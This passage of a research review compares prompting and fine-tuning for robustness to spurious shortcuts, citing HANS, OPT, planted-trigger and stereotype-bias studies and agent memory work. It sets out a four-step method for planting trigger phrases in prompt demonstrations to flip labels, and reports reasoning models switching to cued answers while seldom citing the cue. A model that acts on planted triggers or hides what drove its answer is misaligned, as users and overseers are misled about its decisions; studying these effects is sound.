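| AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 |

GPT-3 scored higher on the shifted data in each case. The contrast set gives the cleanest comparison because the two models scored within a point of each other on the ordinary items. On the edited items, GPT-3 was 8.9 points ahead.

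For MRQA, Si and colleagues also replaced the eight demonstrations in the prompt with eight from the dataset they were testing on, and the score stayed at 77.2. They suggest that demonstrations mostly specify the task and carry little information about what the inputs look like. If so, a model picks up few of a dataset's quirks from a short prompt, as the argument from few examples predicts.

Having few examples does not always protect a model, however. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) also used AdvGLUE, but they fine-tuned a relative of BERT on 64 examples per label in a prompt format. This model lost a larger share of its accuracy on the altered inputs than one fine-tuned on the full datasets. The loss was smaller when they used more examples, a larger model, additional unlabelled text,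 or a combination of models trained with different prompts. GPT-3's good result on AdvGLUE therefore needs some explanation besides the small number of examples, such as its size, its pretraining or its unchanged weights.

### Question answering

Awadalla and colleagues compared many more models and controlled for ordinary accuracy. Their reference dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They adapted each model using SQuAD examples, except in the zero-shot tests, and measured its average score on fifteen other datasets. These included questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, school English exams and medical articles. They measured effective robustness against the trend line for fully fine-tuned models.

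Zero-shot prompting and in-context learning were well above that line, but the fully fine-tuned models had the highest SQuAD scores. The best fine-tuned model did about as well as the best in-context model on the other fifteen datasets, and more than 10 points better on SQuAD. The HANS scores for GPT-3 and RoBERTa follow the same pattern.

Awadalla and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples. Some of their models had a new output layer that marked where the answer started and ended in the passage. With only a few training examples, these models stayed close to the trend for full fine-tuning, so a small training set did not make them more robust. Models fine-tuned on a few examples to write out the answer with their pretrained output layer were more robust. The gain was largest for GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which had relatively good zero-shot ability, and it shrank as the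 number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

That decline in effective robustness is some of the best support for the argument from few examples, since only the amount of task data changes, not the model or the method. But effective robustness can fall even while accuracy on the other datasets rises. A prompted model may also do better on medical articles, for example, because it knows the vocabulary, without being any less prone to shortcuts.

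### The same models with the same number of examples

The main objection to both studies is that they changed several things at once. RoBERTa-large has about 350 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about 500 times as many. The two models also differ in pretraining data and in the number of task examples they received. Any of these differences could explain GPT-3's advantage, and a fine-tuned model of GPT-3's size might have done just as well.

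In 2023, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues tested this in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They used OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They gave each method sixteen examples, split equally among the labels, and repeated every test with ten random samples. Sixteen was close to the limit for prompting, because 32 examples from one of the datasets would not fit in OPT's context window.

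For natural language inference, the examples came from MNLI, without its neutral pairs, or from RTE, a smaller dataset with two labels. The challenge set was the lexical overlap part of HANS. For both prompting and fine-tuning, the model's answer was "Yes" or "No", whichever it gave the higher probability. Fine-tuning updated all the weights over 40 passes through the sixteen examples.

The table shows fine-tuning's average lead over in-context learning, in percentage points, with models of the same size. A negative number means in-context learning was ahead.

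| Model size | RTE examples: RTE accuracy | RTE examples: HANS accuracy | MNLI examples: MNLI accuracy | MNLI examples: HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | +3 | 0 | +7 | 0 |
| 350M | +5 | +1 | +7 | 0 |
| 1.3B | +8 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2.7B | +8 | +3 | +8 | +1 |
| 6.7B | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 13B | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
| 30B | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

Neither in-context learning nor fine-tuning did much better than chance on HANS in models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, so the small differences between them at those sizes mean little. Fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion, the two methods were about level on HANS, and in-context learning was 6 points ahead on MNLI.

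Mosbach and colleagues used Welch's t-test to estimate whether the averages differed by more than the variation between runs would explain. On HANS, in-context learning did significantly better only when they compared a large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. At equal size, models fine-tuned on RTE did at least as well as prompted ones and in some cases significantly better.

Comparisons between models of different sizes show how the earlier studies could have misled readers. With RTE examples, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points on HANS. From those two models alone, a researcher might have concluded that prompting was more robust. But the fine-tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model beat the same prompted model by 2 points. Mosbach and colleagues accept that the finding of Si and colleagues holds for GPT-3, BERT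 and RoBERTa, but not that it holds for prompting and fine-tuning in general.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model with RTE examples gives the closest comparison at equal ordinary accuracy. In Mosbach and colleagues' averages, both methods scored about 62 percent on RTE. On HANS, the fine-tuned model also scored about 62 percent, while the prompted one scored about 50, no better than chance. Fine-tuning was thus the more robust method when the model, the number of examples and ordinary accuracy were all held nearly constant. But a HANS score of 50 percent doesn't show whether the prompted model followed the overlap rule or gave nearly every item the same answer for some other reason.

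Even the prompted 30-billion model was weak. With MNLI examples, it averaged 71.4 percent on MNLI and 56.7 percent on HANS. Only four of the ten samples of demonstrations led to good HANS results, and the best gave 72.3 percent. In tests by Si and colleagues, GPT-3 averaged about 92 percent on the same part of HANS, also with sixteen MNLI demonstrations. This difference between the models is much larger than any difference between prompting and fine-tuning in the table, so OPT's results are a poor guide to how well a stronger model would do when prompted or fine-tuned.

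Comparing PAWS scores provides little evidence about shortcuts because neither prompting nor fine-tuning had taught the models to recognize ordinary paraphrases. With sixteen QQP examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0 percent on QQP, where always giving the more common answer would score 63.2 percent. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of open models, in five sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning was ahead on HANS by 2 points at 410 million, 5 at 1.4 billion, 8 at 6.9 billion and 6 at 12 billion, and the two methods were level at 2.8 billion. The difference was significant at most sizes, so the result for medium-sized models is not specific to OPT. Pythia has no 30-billion version, so the experiment couldn't test whether the methods would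 be level at that size too.

### How the choice of checkpoint changes the result

During fine-tuning, researchers save copies of the model at several stages, called checkpoints, and then choose one to use. For the table above, Mosbach and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary RTE or MNLI items. They also tried choosing the one with the best accuracy on HANS, which gave these differences for the larger models:

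| Model size | RTE examples: RTE accuracy | RTE examples: HANS accuracy | MNLI examples: MNLI accuracy | MNLI examples: HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B | +2 | +11 | +4 | +4 |
| 6.7B | −1 | +15 | −6 | +12 |
| 13B | −2 | +14 | −7 | +11 |
| 30B | −2 | +6 | −10 | +10 |

At 30 billion parameters, too, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS, but only when HANS itself was used to pick the checkpoint. On MNLI, it was 6 to 10 points behind. The tables therefore only partly support Mosbach and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning did better at this size on both ordinary and challenge items.

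Choosing a checkpoint by its HANS accuracy gives the fine-tuned model information that the prompted model did not get. It requires labelled items that reveal the shortcut, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut won't have any. It also makes the final score too high, because Mosbach and colleagues reported accuracy on the same items they had used to choose the checkpoint. HANS accuracy rose and fell sharply during some training runs, so the best score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck.

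One could give in-context learning a similar advantage by choosing the demonstrations that do best on HANS. With the best of ten prompts made from MNLI examples, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 percent, while the fine-tuned models averaged about 67 percent with the best checkpoint from each run. With RTE examples, the model scored 65.4 percent with its best prompt, and the fine-tuned models averaged about 66 percent. The comparison is rough because it sets the best of ten prompts against an average over ten training runs, but it suggests that much of fine-tuning's advantage at this size came from selecting the best checkpoints.

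Such selection can require only a few examples when the shortcut is known. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random HANS items were enough to tell good checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model from bad ones. Accuracy on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut could write a few dozen counterexamples and use them to choose a checkpoint or a prompt.

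Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned models on up to 128 examples. For the smallest models, ordinary accuracy rose but HANS accuracy stayed low, similar to what Utama and colleagues had found with RoBERTa-large. For the larger models, HANS accuracy rose too, whether they chose checkpoints by ordinary accuracy or by HANS accuracy. They attribute the difference from Utama and colleagues' result to model size. They also cite work in which BERT-like models did well on HANS after fine-tuning for long enough on a whole dataset.

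This weakens the first step of the argument from few examples, which is that models learn shortcuts through exposure to task data. Given more task data, the larger OPT models seem to have learned the task faster than they learned the overlap rule. However, the experiments covered a narrow range of dataset sizes. A random sample of 128 MNLI pairs would usually contain no pair that strictly contradicts the rule and perhaps one that supports it, so these experiments can't show what happens after training on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

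### Drawing inferences from given facts

Later work compared the two methods using much more data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a training set with putting all or a large part of that set in the prompt. To answer the test questions, the model had to infer something that the training text implied but did not state.

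A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't answer "Who is A's son?", a weakness called the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues tested for it with 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. One sentence, for example, began with "Daphne Barrington" and then named a film she had directed. The model then had to pick the right name from four, given only the description. It got nearly all of these right when the sentences were in the prompt but almost none after fine-tuning, although random guessing would have scored 25 percent.

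Most of the other tests used made-up words, so that the model could not rely on facts from pretraining:

- **Comparisons.** The training text included statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning did better, but by a smaller margin than with the celebrities.
- **Syllogisms.** Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and in-context learning did much better still.
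- **A system of categories.** About 2,200 short documents described 110 kinds of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the names and properties. In-context learning was moderately better overall. When the documents gave only a single fact about a category, both methods did badly and in-context learning had almost no advantage.

Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data stated more of its implications explicitly. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to write down inferences from the training text and added them to the fine-tuning data, which often matched or beat in-context learning. Fine-tuning on the original text seems to have stored the facts in a form that the model could use in only one direction.

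These results do not support the argument that learning from few examples protects a model from shortcuts, because the prompts were not short. Both methods had the same data, except on the largest datasets, where the prompt contained an eighth of the documents. The advantage of in-context learning must have come from how the model used the information rather than from seeing less of it.

These results also do not show that in-context learning resists shortcuts. In the reversal tests, the given facts determine the answer. If femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp, and the model only has to make that inference. Underspecified demonstrations, such as the film and restaurant reviews, fit more than one rule. A model that is good at drawing conclusions from its prompt can find both the sentiment rule and the topic rule, but that skill doesn't help it determine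 which one the user wants, and might even make it more sensitive to the wrong one. For example, GPT-3 readily copied stereotyped answers from its demonstrations when Si and colleagues tested it for social bias.

The celebrity test includes something like a shortcut. After fine-tuning, the model always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever description it received. It did not do this when the same sentences were in the prompt, but there it could look up the description and find the name beside it. When a spurious feature predicts the label in every demonstration, the model has no such answer to look up in the prompt.

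### Learning an invented grammar

The most recent of the matched comparisons, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), used artificial languages. Ghosh, Das and colleagues taught 18 open models to recognize strings of symbols that followed an invented grammar. The models had between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters and came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. None was newer than 2024, and all were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each received the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt, with no explanation of the task.

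Ghosh and colleagues measured learning by comparing the probabilities a model gave to new grammatical strings and to strings with a single error. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical string gets a better score than a random faulty one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every grammatical string scores better than every faulty one. They compared fine-tuning at its best stage with prompting at the best number of repetitions of the examples.

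Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same grammar, although in-context learning came close in a few models. Every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99 with enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. In-context learning also depended heavily on the language's symbols, and it worked worst with symbols that had rarely occurred in pretraining.

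Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the altered languages without further training. Fine-tuning had done better on familiar material, but the two methods did equally well on these languages. Both coped with a single changed rule but not with larger changes.

Unlike HANS, this test does not separate the intended rule from a shortcut. Even a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no basis for judging strings built on altered rules, except where the two grammars agreed, so poor performance on a heavily changed language is not evidence that a model learned the wrong rule.

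Ghosh and colleagues also compared the two methods on MNLI, using pairs from some genres of text as examples and testing the models on others. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on both the familiar and the new genres. They suspect that some models' pretraining data included MNLI, since Qwen 2.5 7B did far better than the rest with either method. They did not use HANS or any other test for a known shortcut.

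Ghosh and colleagues also criticize the earlier comparisons. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned for only two to five passes over the data, which may have been too few for a fair test. Ghosh and colleagues also object that Mosbach and colleagues' measure of success was not comparable between the two methods, because prompting changes the text before the answer and fine-tuning changes the weights. This objection would be serious if the score were the probability of one correct answer. It has less force here because Mosbach and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the same input, much as Ghosh and colleagues compared right and wrong labels on MNLI.

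### Planted shortcuts in larger fine-tuned models

Experiments with planted shortcuts come closer to the original question, because the researcher knows which spurious feature is in the data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted shortcuts in reviews and comments, then fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on them. In one version, they added the word "honestly" to none of the neutral comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. They then tested the models on one set of comments with the same pattern and another with the pattern reversed, so that "honestly" was most common in neutral comments.

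Zhou and colleagues also planted subtler features. Some comments began with a sentence naming the country or city where they were written, and countries went with stronger emotions. In another version, a language model rewrote the comments in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, with Shakespeare for the stronger emotions. For beer reviews, models had to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth, and they added a passage about its smell that had the same rating. Each cell below gives the F1 score, averaged over the labels and multiplied by 100, first with the usual pattern and then with the pattern changed.

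| Planted feature | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 83.4 / 35.3 | 76.1 / 44.2 | 67.5 / 56.5 | 71.4 / 48.5 |
| Country or city | 84.5 / 41.8 | 74.0 / 72.1 | 71.8 / 70.8 | 77.8 / 76.7 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 64.2 / 19.2 | 57.3 / 25.9 | 49.6 / 15.7 | 56.9 / 20.2 |
| Rating of the smell | 90.5 / 69.4 | 79.7 / 77.2 | 78.8 / 69.9 | 66.7 / 44.1 |

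The country or city barely affected the Llama models, though it had greatly reduced BERT's performance. But writing style hurt all four models, and on the beer reviews Llama 3 8B's performance fell about as much as BERT's. Larger or newer models were not reliably better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may detect subtle features that a weaker one misses, making it more vulnerable to shortcuts based on them. When they weakened the planted link, the differences between the two tests generally shrank.

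The result for writing style needs some caution, because the rewriting may have blurred the emotion in some comments or shortened them, leaving the models with less information apart from the style. This can't explain the result for "honestly", where the rest of the text stayed the same.

Fine-tuning can still teach a modern language model a shortcut, even though the larger OPT models got better on HANS with more examples. One likely reason for the difference is that the planted features were spread through the whole training set and closely tied to the labels, while the strict overlap rule applies to well under 1 percent of MNLI pairs. The fine-tuning method also matters. Shuieh and colleagues found in 2025 that methods that learn from preferences between answers could be relatively robust to spurious correlations in mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers held up better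 on complex tasks with a lot of context.

Neither of these studies included in-context learning, so they can't show whether the same models would have resisted the same shortcuts in a prompt. A direct test would give one model the same examples with the same planted feature, once in the prompt and once as fine-tuning data, and compare the results at similar ordinary accuracy. A limited search found no such comparison on models released in 2025 or 2026. For HANS, the closest matched evidence is still the work on OPT and Pythia, base models from 2022 and 2023. Ghosh and colleagues left instruction-tuned models to future work, and Lampinen and colleagues did the same for models that reason at length before answering.

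## Shortcuts picked up from the examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a shortcut from its prompt with no change to its weights. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) showed this by planting shortcuts in the prompt's examples.

### A trigger planted in the demonstrations

One of their datasets was SST-2, whose sentences come from film reviews. The test has four steps:

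1. Choose a trigger that has nothing to do with sentiment, such as a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut."
2. Choose one label, for example positive, and add the trigger to the end of every demonstration with that label.
3. Put the demonstrations in the prompt, four in the main experiment.
4. Add the trigger to the end of test reviews with the other label and measure how far accuracy falls.

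The trigger should make no difference if the model relies on sentiment, but a model that relies on the trigger will label negative reviews containing it as positive. The paper gives the main trigger word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another.

Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four of OPT. Besides SST-2, they used film reviews (MR), product reviews (CR) and social media posts that are either offensive or not (OLID). Because in-context learning varies a lot from prompt to prompt, they averaged over the ten prompts that had done best on validation data. OPT-13B, the largest model, had these accuracies in percent:

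| Dataset | No trigger | Trigger word | Trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.0 | 75.4 | 62.3 |
| MR | 91.6 | 76.0 | 60.5 |
| CR | 92.3 | 67.9 | 57.7 |
| OLID | 80.1 | 65.0 | 48.0 |

On SST-2, the model's accuracy fell by 20.6 points with the trigger word and 33.7 with the sentence. It still got more than 60 percent right, so it still used sentiment to some extent. GPT2-large used it less. On MR, the trigger word lowered its accuracy from 63.5 to 22.0 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

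The extra words might have lowered accuracy by making the text harder to read, so Tang and colleagues ran two controls. With the trigger only in the demonstrations, accuracy on unaltered test items mostly changed by less than 5 points, and the largest change was a gain of 6.4. With the trigger only in the test items, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. The large drops therefore required the trigger in both places. However, if the altered prompt made a model favor the positive label in general, the first control would barely show it, because gains on positive reviews would largely offset losses on negative ones. Such a shift could explain some of the drop, and results for each label would show how much.

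Tang and colleagues then varied one thing at a time, mostly using the trigger sentence. The trigger had the most effect at the end of the text and the least when its position was random. Repeating a trigger word made the drop larger. A writing style also worked as a trigger when the demonstrations with one label resembled Shakespeare or the Bible. Prompts that did better on ordinary validation data were no more resistant to triggers than the others.

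The drop generally shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. It was largest with two for every OPT model except the 13-billion-parameter one, where it was largest with four. But in prompts with eight demonstrations, planting the trigger in just one caused a larger drop than planting it in all four that had the chosen label. The reason is unclear. Still, a model can learn a shortcut from one conspicuous demonstration, even in a prompt too short to reveal the weak correlations in a dataset.

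### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in a prompt. Part of their evidence is that the trigger word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy by an average of 33.7 points over the three review datasets, and GPT2-base's by only 1.0. But GPT2-base scored between 50 and 52 percent without any trigger, about what guessing would give, so its small drop isn't evidence of robustness. The trigger sentence also lowered its accuracy on CR from 52.4 percent to 9.9, which shows that it was vulnerable to triggers too.

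The OPT models give a better test, since all of them could do the tasks. The first two columns below show their average drops over the four datasets, in percentage points. The last column comes from a different task, where the model had to find the director's name in a question about a film. There, Tang and colleagues put a trigger on both sides of the director's name in the demonstrations, but around an actor's name in the test questions.

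| Model | Trigger word, average | Trigger sentence, average | Trigger sentence, CR only | Trigger word, director's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

With the trigger word, the 13-billion-parameter model did lose about twice as much as the others. With the sentence, the average losses were nearly equal, and on CR the largest model lost the least. On the director task, the drop shrank as the models grew. A second extraction task, finding departure dates in questions about flights, showed no clear trend. The claim therefore holds only for some combinations of task and trigger.

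*Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives better evidence for a link with model size. In one of its tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking, which depends on the odds and not on how the bet turned out. For example, a bet that loses $100 nine times in ten and otherwise wins $50 is a bad one, even for someone who wins. In all the demonstrations, good bets had won and bad bets had lost, so judging by the result fitted every example. The test items included good bets that lost and bad bets that won. Smaller models answered these almost at random, while larger models could get them consistently wrong because they had picked up the pattern in the demonstrations.

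A possible reason, cited by Song and colleagues, is that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including spurious ones. But larger models are also better at the intended task, which makes them less reliant on spurious links. These opposing effects may explain why OPT's results differ so much from one task to another.

### Differences in length

Someone writing a prompt could easily choose longer examples for one label than for the other by accident, whereas nobody would accidentally add "This is a shortcut." to their examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested the effect of this imbalance on seven two-label datasets, including HANS and a version of PAWS, which they used as ordinary datasets. For a prompt of sixteen examples, they took the eight longest with one label and the eight shortest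 with the other. They then sorted the test items into six groups by length.

All five models tested, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, could pick up the difference in length between demonstrations with different labels. They did worse on test items whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations with the same label. The selection of demonstrations was deliberately extreme, but in a milder version with HANS, an average difference of about three words still had an effect. Among OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference.

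The effect generally appeared at about eight demonstrations and grew stronger up to 32, whereas Tang and colleagues had found the opposite for a trigger sentence. Perhaps one example is enough to make a trigger stand out, while a difference in length only becomes apparent over several. The length difference between the labels was largest in the prompts with the fewest demonstrations, because Schoch and Ji could use only the most extreme examples there. Having very few demonstrations still seems to offer some protection against a feature like length.

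Schoch and Ji also fine-tuned the same models on 200 examples with the same bias, and these models picked up the bias too. Most studies don't compare prompting and fine-tuning directly. This one nearly does, but fine-tuning used more than twelve times as many examples as prompting, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

A prompt could also undo the bias. Schoch and Ji gave sixteen randomly chosen demonstrations to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that had learned to associate one label with short texts, and its accuracy no longer depended much on length. Demonstrations with the opposite bias worked less well because the model replaced its old bias with the new one. Random selection helps only if the dataset is balanced, because if long texts are more common under one label, a random prompt will tend to reproduce the difference.

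### One-sided answers

The answers in a set of demonstrations can mislead a model too. Si and colleagues studied this in GPT-3 with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous. Their text gives no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer is a neutral one such as "Cannot be determined." In the other half, the text contains the answer. The bias score in the table is 0 if the model shows no preference for the stereotyped answer and 100 if it always gives that answer. All the prompts except the first had eight demonstrations.

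| Demonstrations | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, answerable | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Balanced mixture | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous, neutral answers | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
| Ambiguous, stereotyped answers | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous, answers against the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyped answers plus an instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 | 1.9 |

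Stereotyped demonstrations cut GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 96.8 percent to 2.6 percent. Si and colleagues conclude that the model picks up the bias in its examples. But demonstrations that went against the stereotype had almost the same effect, and the model still leaned toward stereotyped answers. If it had copied the direction of the bias, its answers should have leaned against the stereotype. A simpler explanation is that it learned never to choose the neutral option and used its own preferences to pick a person. That rule does no harm on answerable questions, where accuracy rose above 97 percent. When every demonstration had the neutral answer, the model learned the reverse rule and got most of the answerable questions wrong.

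The instruction in the last row asked GPT-3 to treat people equally and to choose the unknown option when it lacked information. It restored accuracy on ambiguous questions to 96.6 percent, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 97.3 to 51.5 percent because the model now chose the unknown option too often. The balanced demonstrations worked better than the instruction, matching its accuracy on ambiguous questions and scoring 24.5 points higher on answerable ones.

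GPT-3 did copy the direction of the bias in its demonstrations on WinoBias, a test of how models interpret pronouns. If a sentence mentions a doctor and a nurse and then says "she", a model that relies on stereotypes will take "she" to mean the nurse, even when it refers to the doctor. On the harder sentences, where the answer depends on knowledge of the world, GPT-3 with sixteen balanced demonstrations got 89.2 percent right when the answer fitted the stereotype and 81.1 percent when it didn't. With only stereotypical demonstrations, the figures were 93.4 and 42.4 percent. With only counter-stereotypical ones, they were 50.8 and 80.8 percent. The stereotypical demonstrations misled GPT-3 much less when grammar alone determined the answer, producing a gap of 12 points instead of 51.

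A model can also respond to how often each label appears in the prompt, or in what order. Schoch and Ji recount that Zhao and colleagues described two such tendencies in 2021: majority-label bias, which favors the most common answer among the demonstrations, and recency bias, which favors answers from near the end of the prompt. Neither depends on the content of the test item. Majority-label bias isn't always a mistake, since the labels in a random sample carry some information about how common each one is, but the order of the examples is usually uninformative.

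The order of the demonstrations also mattered on WinoBias, but recency bias can't fully explain the effect. When Si and colleagues put all the stereotypical demonstrations last in a balanced prompt, the gap on the harder sentences grew from 8.1 to 13.2 points. It grew even more, to 21.0 points, when they put the counter-stereotypical ones last, although recency bias should have narrowed it. Shuffling the demonstrations at random gave the smallest gap.

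### When following the pattern is a mistake

A model that follows a planted trigger is arguably doing nothing wrong. If every example ending in "This is a shortcut." is labeled positive, the user may well intend the phrase as a signal. Models sometimes give this reason for following such a pattern. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) showed models several easy questions with a black square next to each correct answer, then a harder question with the square next to an option that could be wrong. In one response, a Gemini model worked out that A was correct but concluded, "I need to select the option marked with the black square."

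Whether that is an error depends on what the user wants, and prompts often indicate this through more than the pattern of labels. Tang and colleagues used the label words "positive" and "negative", in some prompts after the word "Sentiment:", which makes the task fairly clear. With labels such as 1 and 0, there would be much less basis for choosing sentiment over the trigger, and the demonstrations would leave the task underspecified.

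Following the single planted trigger is also hard to defend as a reading of the examples. In that prompt, three of the four demonstrations with the chosen label had no trigger. A trigger-based rule that fits them all would have to be something like "positive if the trigger is there, otherwise go by sentiment", while sentiment alone explains every example. The objection is even weaker for length, because a user who happens to pick long positive reviews and short negative ones isn't trying to communicate anything by it.

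The BBQ demonstrations are a harder case because they gave a person as the answer to questions that had no answer, so GPT-3 was arguably following the examples. Its answers were wrong by the test's standard, and possibly harmful, but mostly because of the prompt.

Ideally, a model would follow correct cues and ignore wrong ones. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B." They picked questions that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong without a cue, then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct suggestions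 as for wrong ones.

### Planted triggers in recent models

Gupta and colleagues also used black squares, in a version where the square always marks a wrong option in the final question. On questions it could answer correctly without the squares, Gemma 2 2B switched to the marked option 44.0 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 28.4 percent of the time. The Llama figure is uncertain because the model often answered all the example questions again before the final one. It could be anywhere from 6.5 to 53.9 percent, depending on how those responses are scored.

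Training the models to ignore a user's suggested answer only partly carried over to the squares. The best of the four methods reduced Gemma's rate to 19.6 percent, but two others hardly changed it. For Llama, only one method clearly lowered the rate by more than chance.

This may be partly because the training left the mechanism for following cues in place. Earlier work had identified a small group of attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that carry a cue to the answer and already exist after pretraining. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they had without the cue. In the trained models, this corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors that cues had caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. These figures combine several kinds of cue, not just squares.

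Both models date from 2024 and are small. Chua and Evans tested larger ones that reason before answering, including DeepSeek R1. Seven kinds of cue, including the squares, made these models switch answers in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases, though some models resisted particular cues. Random variation accounted for switches in about 1 to 5 percent of cases. When the reasoning models switched to the option marked with a square, their responses cited the square as an influence only 17 to 35 percent of the time. The other responses don't show whether the model treated the square as an instruction.

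In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 2025 open reasoning model, to resist arguments for a wrong option. After training with one of their two methods, the model switched to wrong options less often on average across five other cues, including the squares. At least some of these cues were therefore affecting it before the training.

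Planted patterns therefore still influenced models from 2024 and 2025. A limited search found no published test of this kind on the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much such patterns influence them.

### Stored experience

In 2026, the examples in a prompt often come from the model's own past work. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can save records of their actions and retrieve similar ones for a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves records that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is the right action. The agent may then learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions it, even if the current task doesn't call for it.

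*The Trap of Trajectory* tested four memory systems on household chores, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. With Qwen3.6-27B as the underlying model, every memory system raised accuracy on ordinary tasks in all four settings, but also made the agent more likely to act on spurious patterns in all of them. On ALFWorld, the memory system AriGraph raised accuracy from 51.9 to 86.2 percent, while the "spurious reasoning ratio" rose from 7–16 percent to 46–77 percent, depending on the type of spurious pattern. The main text doesn't define this ratio exactly, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. The paper's explanation is that the memory systems retrieve records by similarity or association, which finds misleading records as readily as useful ones.

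A bad example in an ordinary prompt affects only one response, but an agent may save the result and retrieve it later. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an error in one record can affect the current task, and how the record of that task can then carry the error into later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) adds that an agent may draw a faulty general rule from its experience, act on it, and then save the rule again based on the results. Keeping only records of successful tasks doesn't fully solve this problem. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an action that worked in one situation may not suit the next.

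*The Trap of Trajectory* also tests a remedy. Entries that an agent writes in the same situation share some features that merely reflect that situation. The method subtracts the average of these entries' numerical representations from each one, so that the shared features count for less in later searches. At retrieval, it ranks an entry lower if its match to the current task seems to rest on such features. With AriGraph and a Llama 4 model on ALFWorld, the three spurious reasoning ratios fell by 18 to 19 points each, and accuracy rose from 71.6 to 83.2 percent. The lowest ratio was still about 20 percent.

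### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

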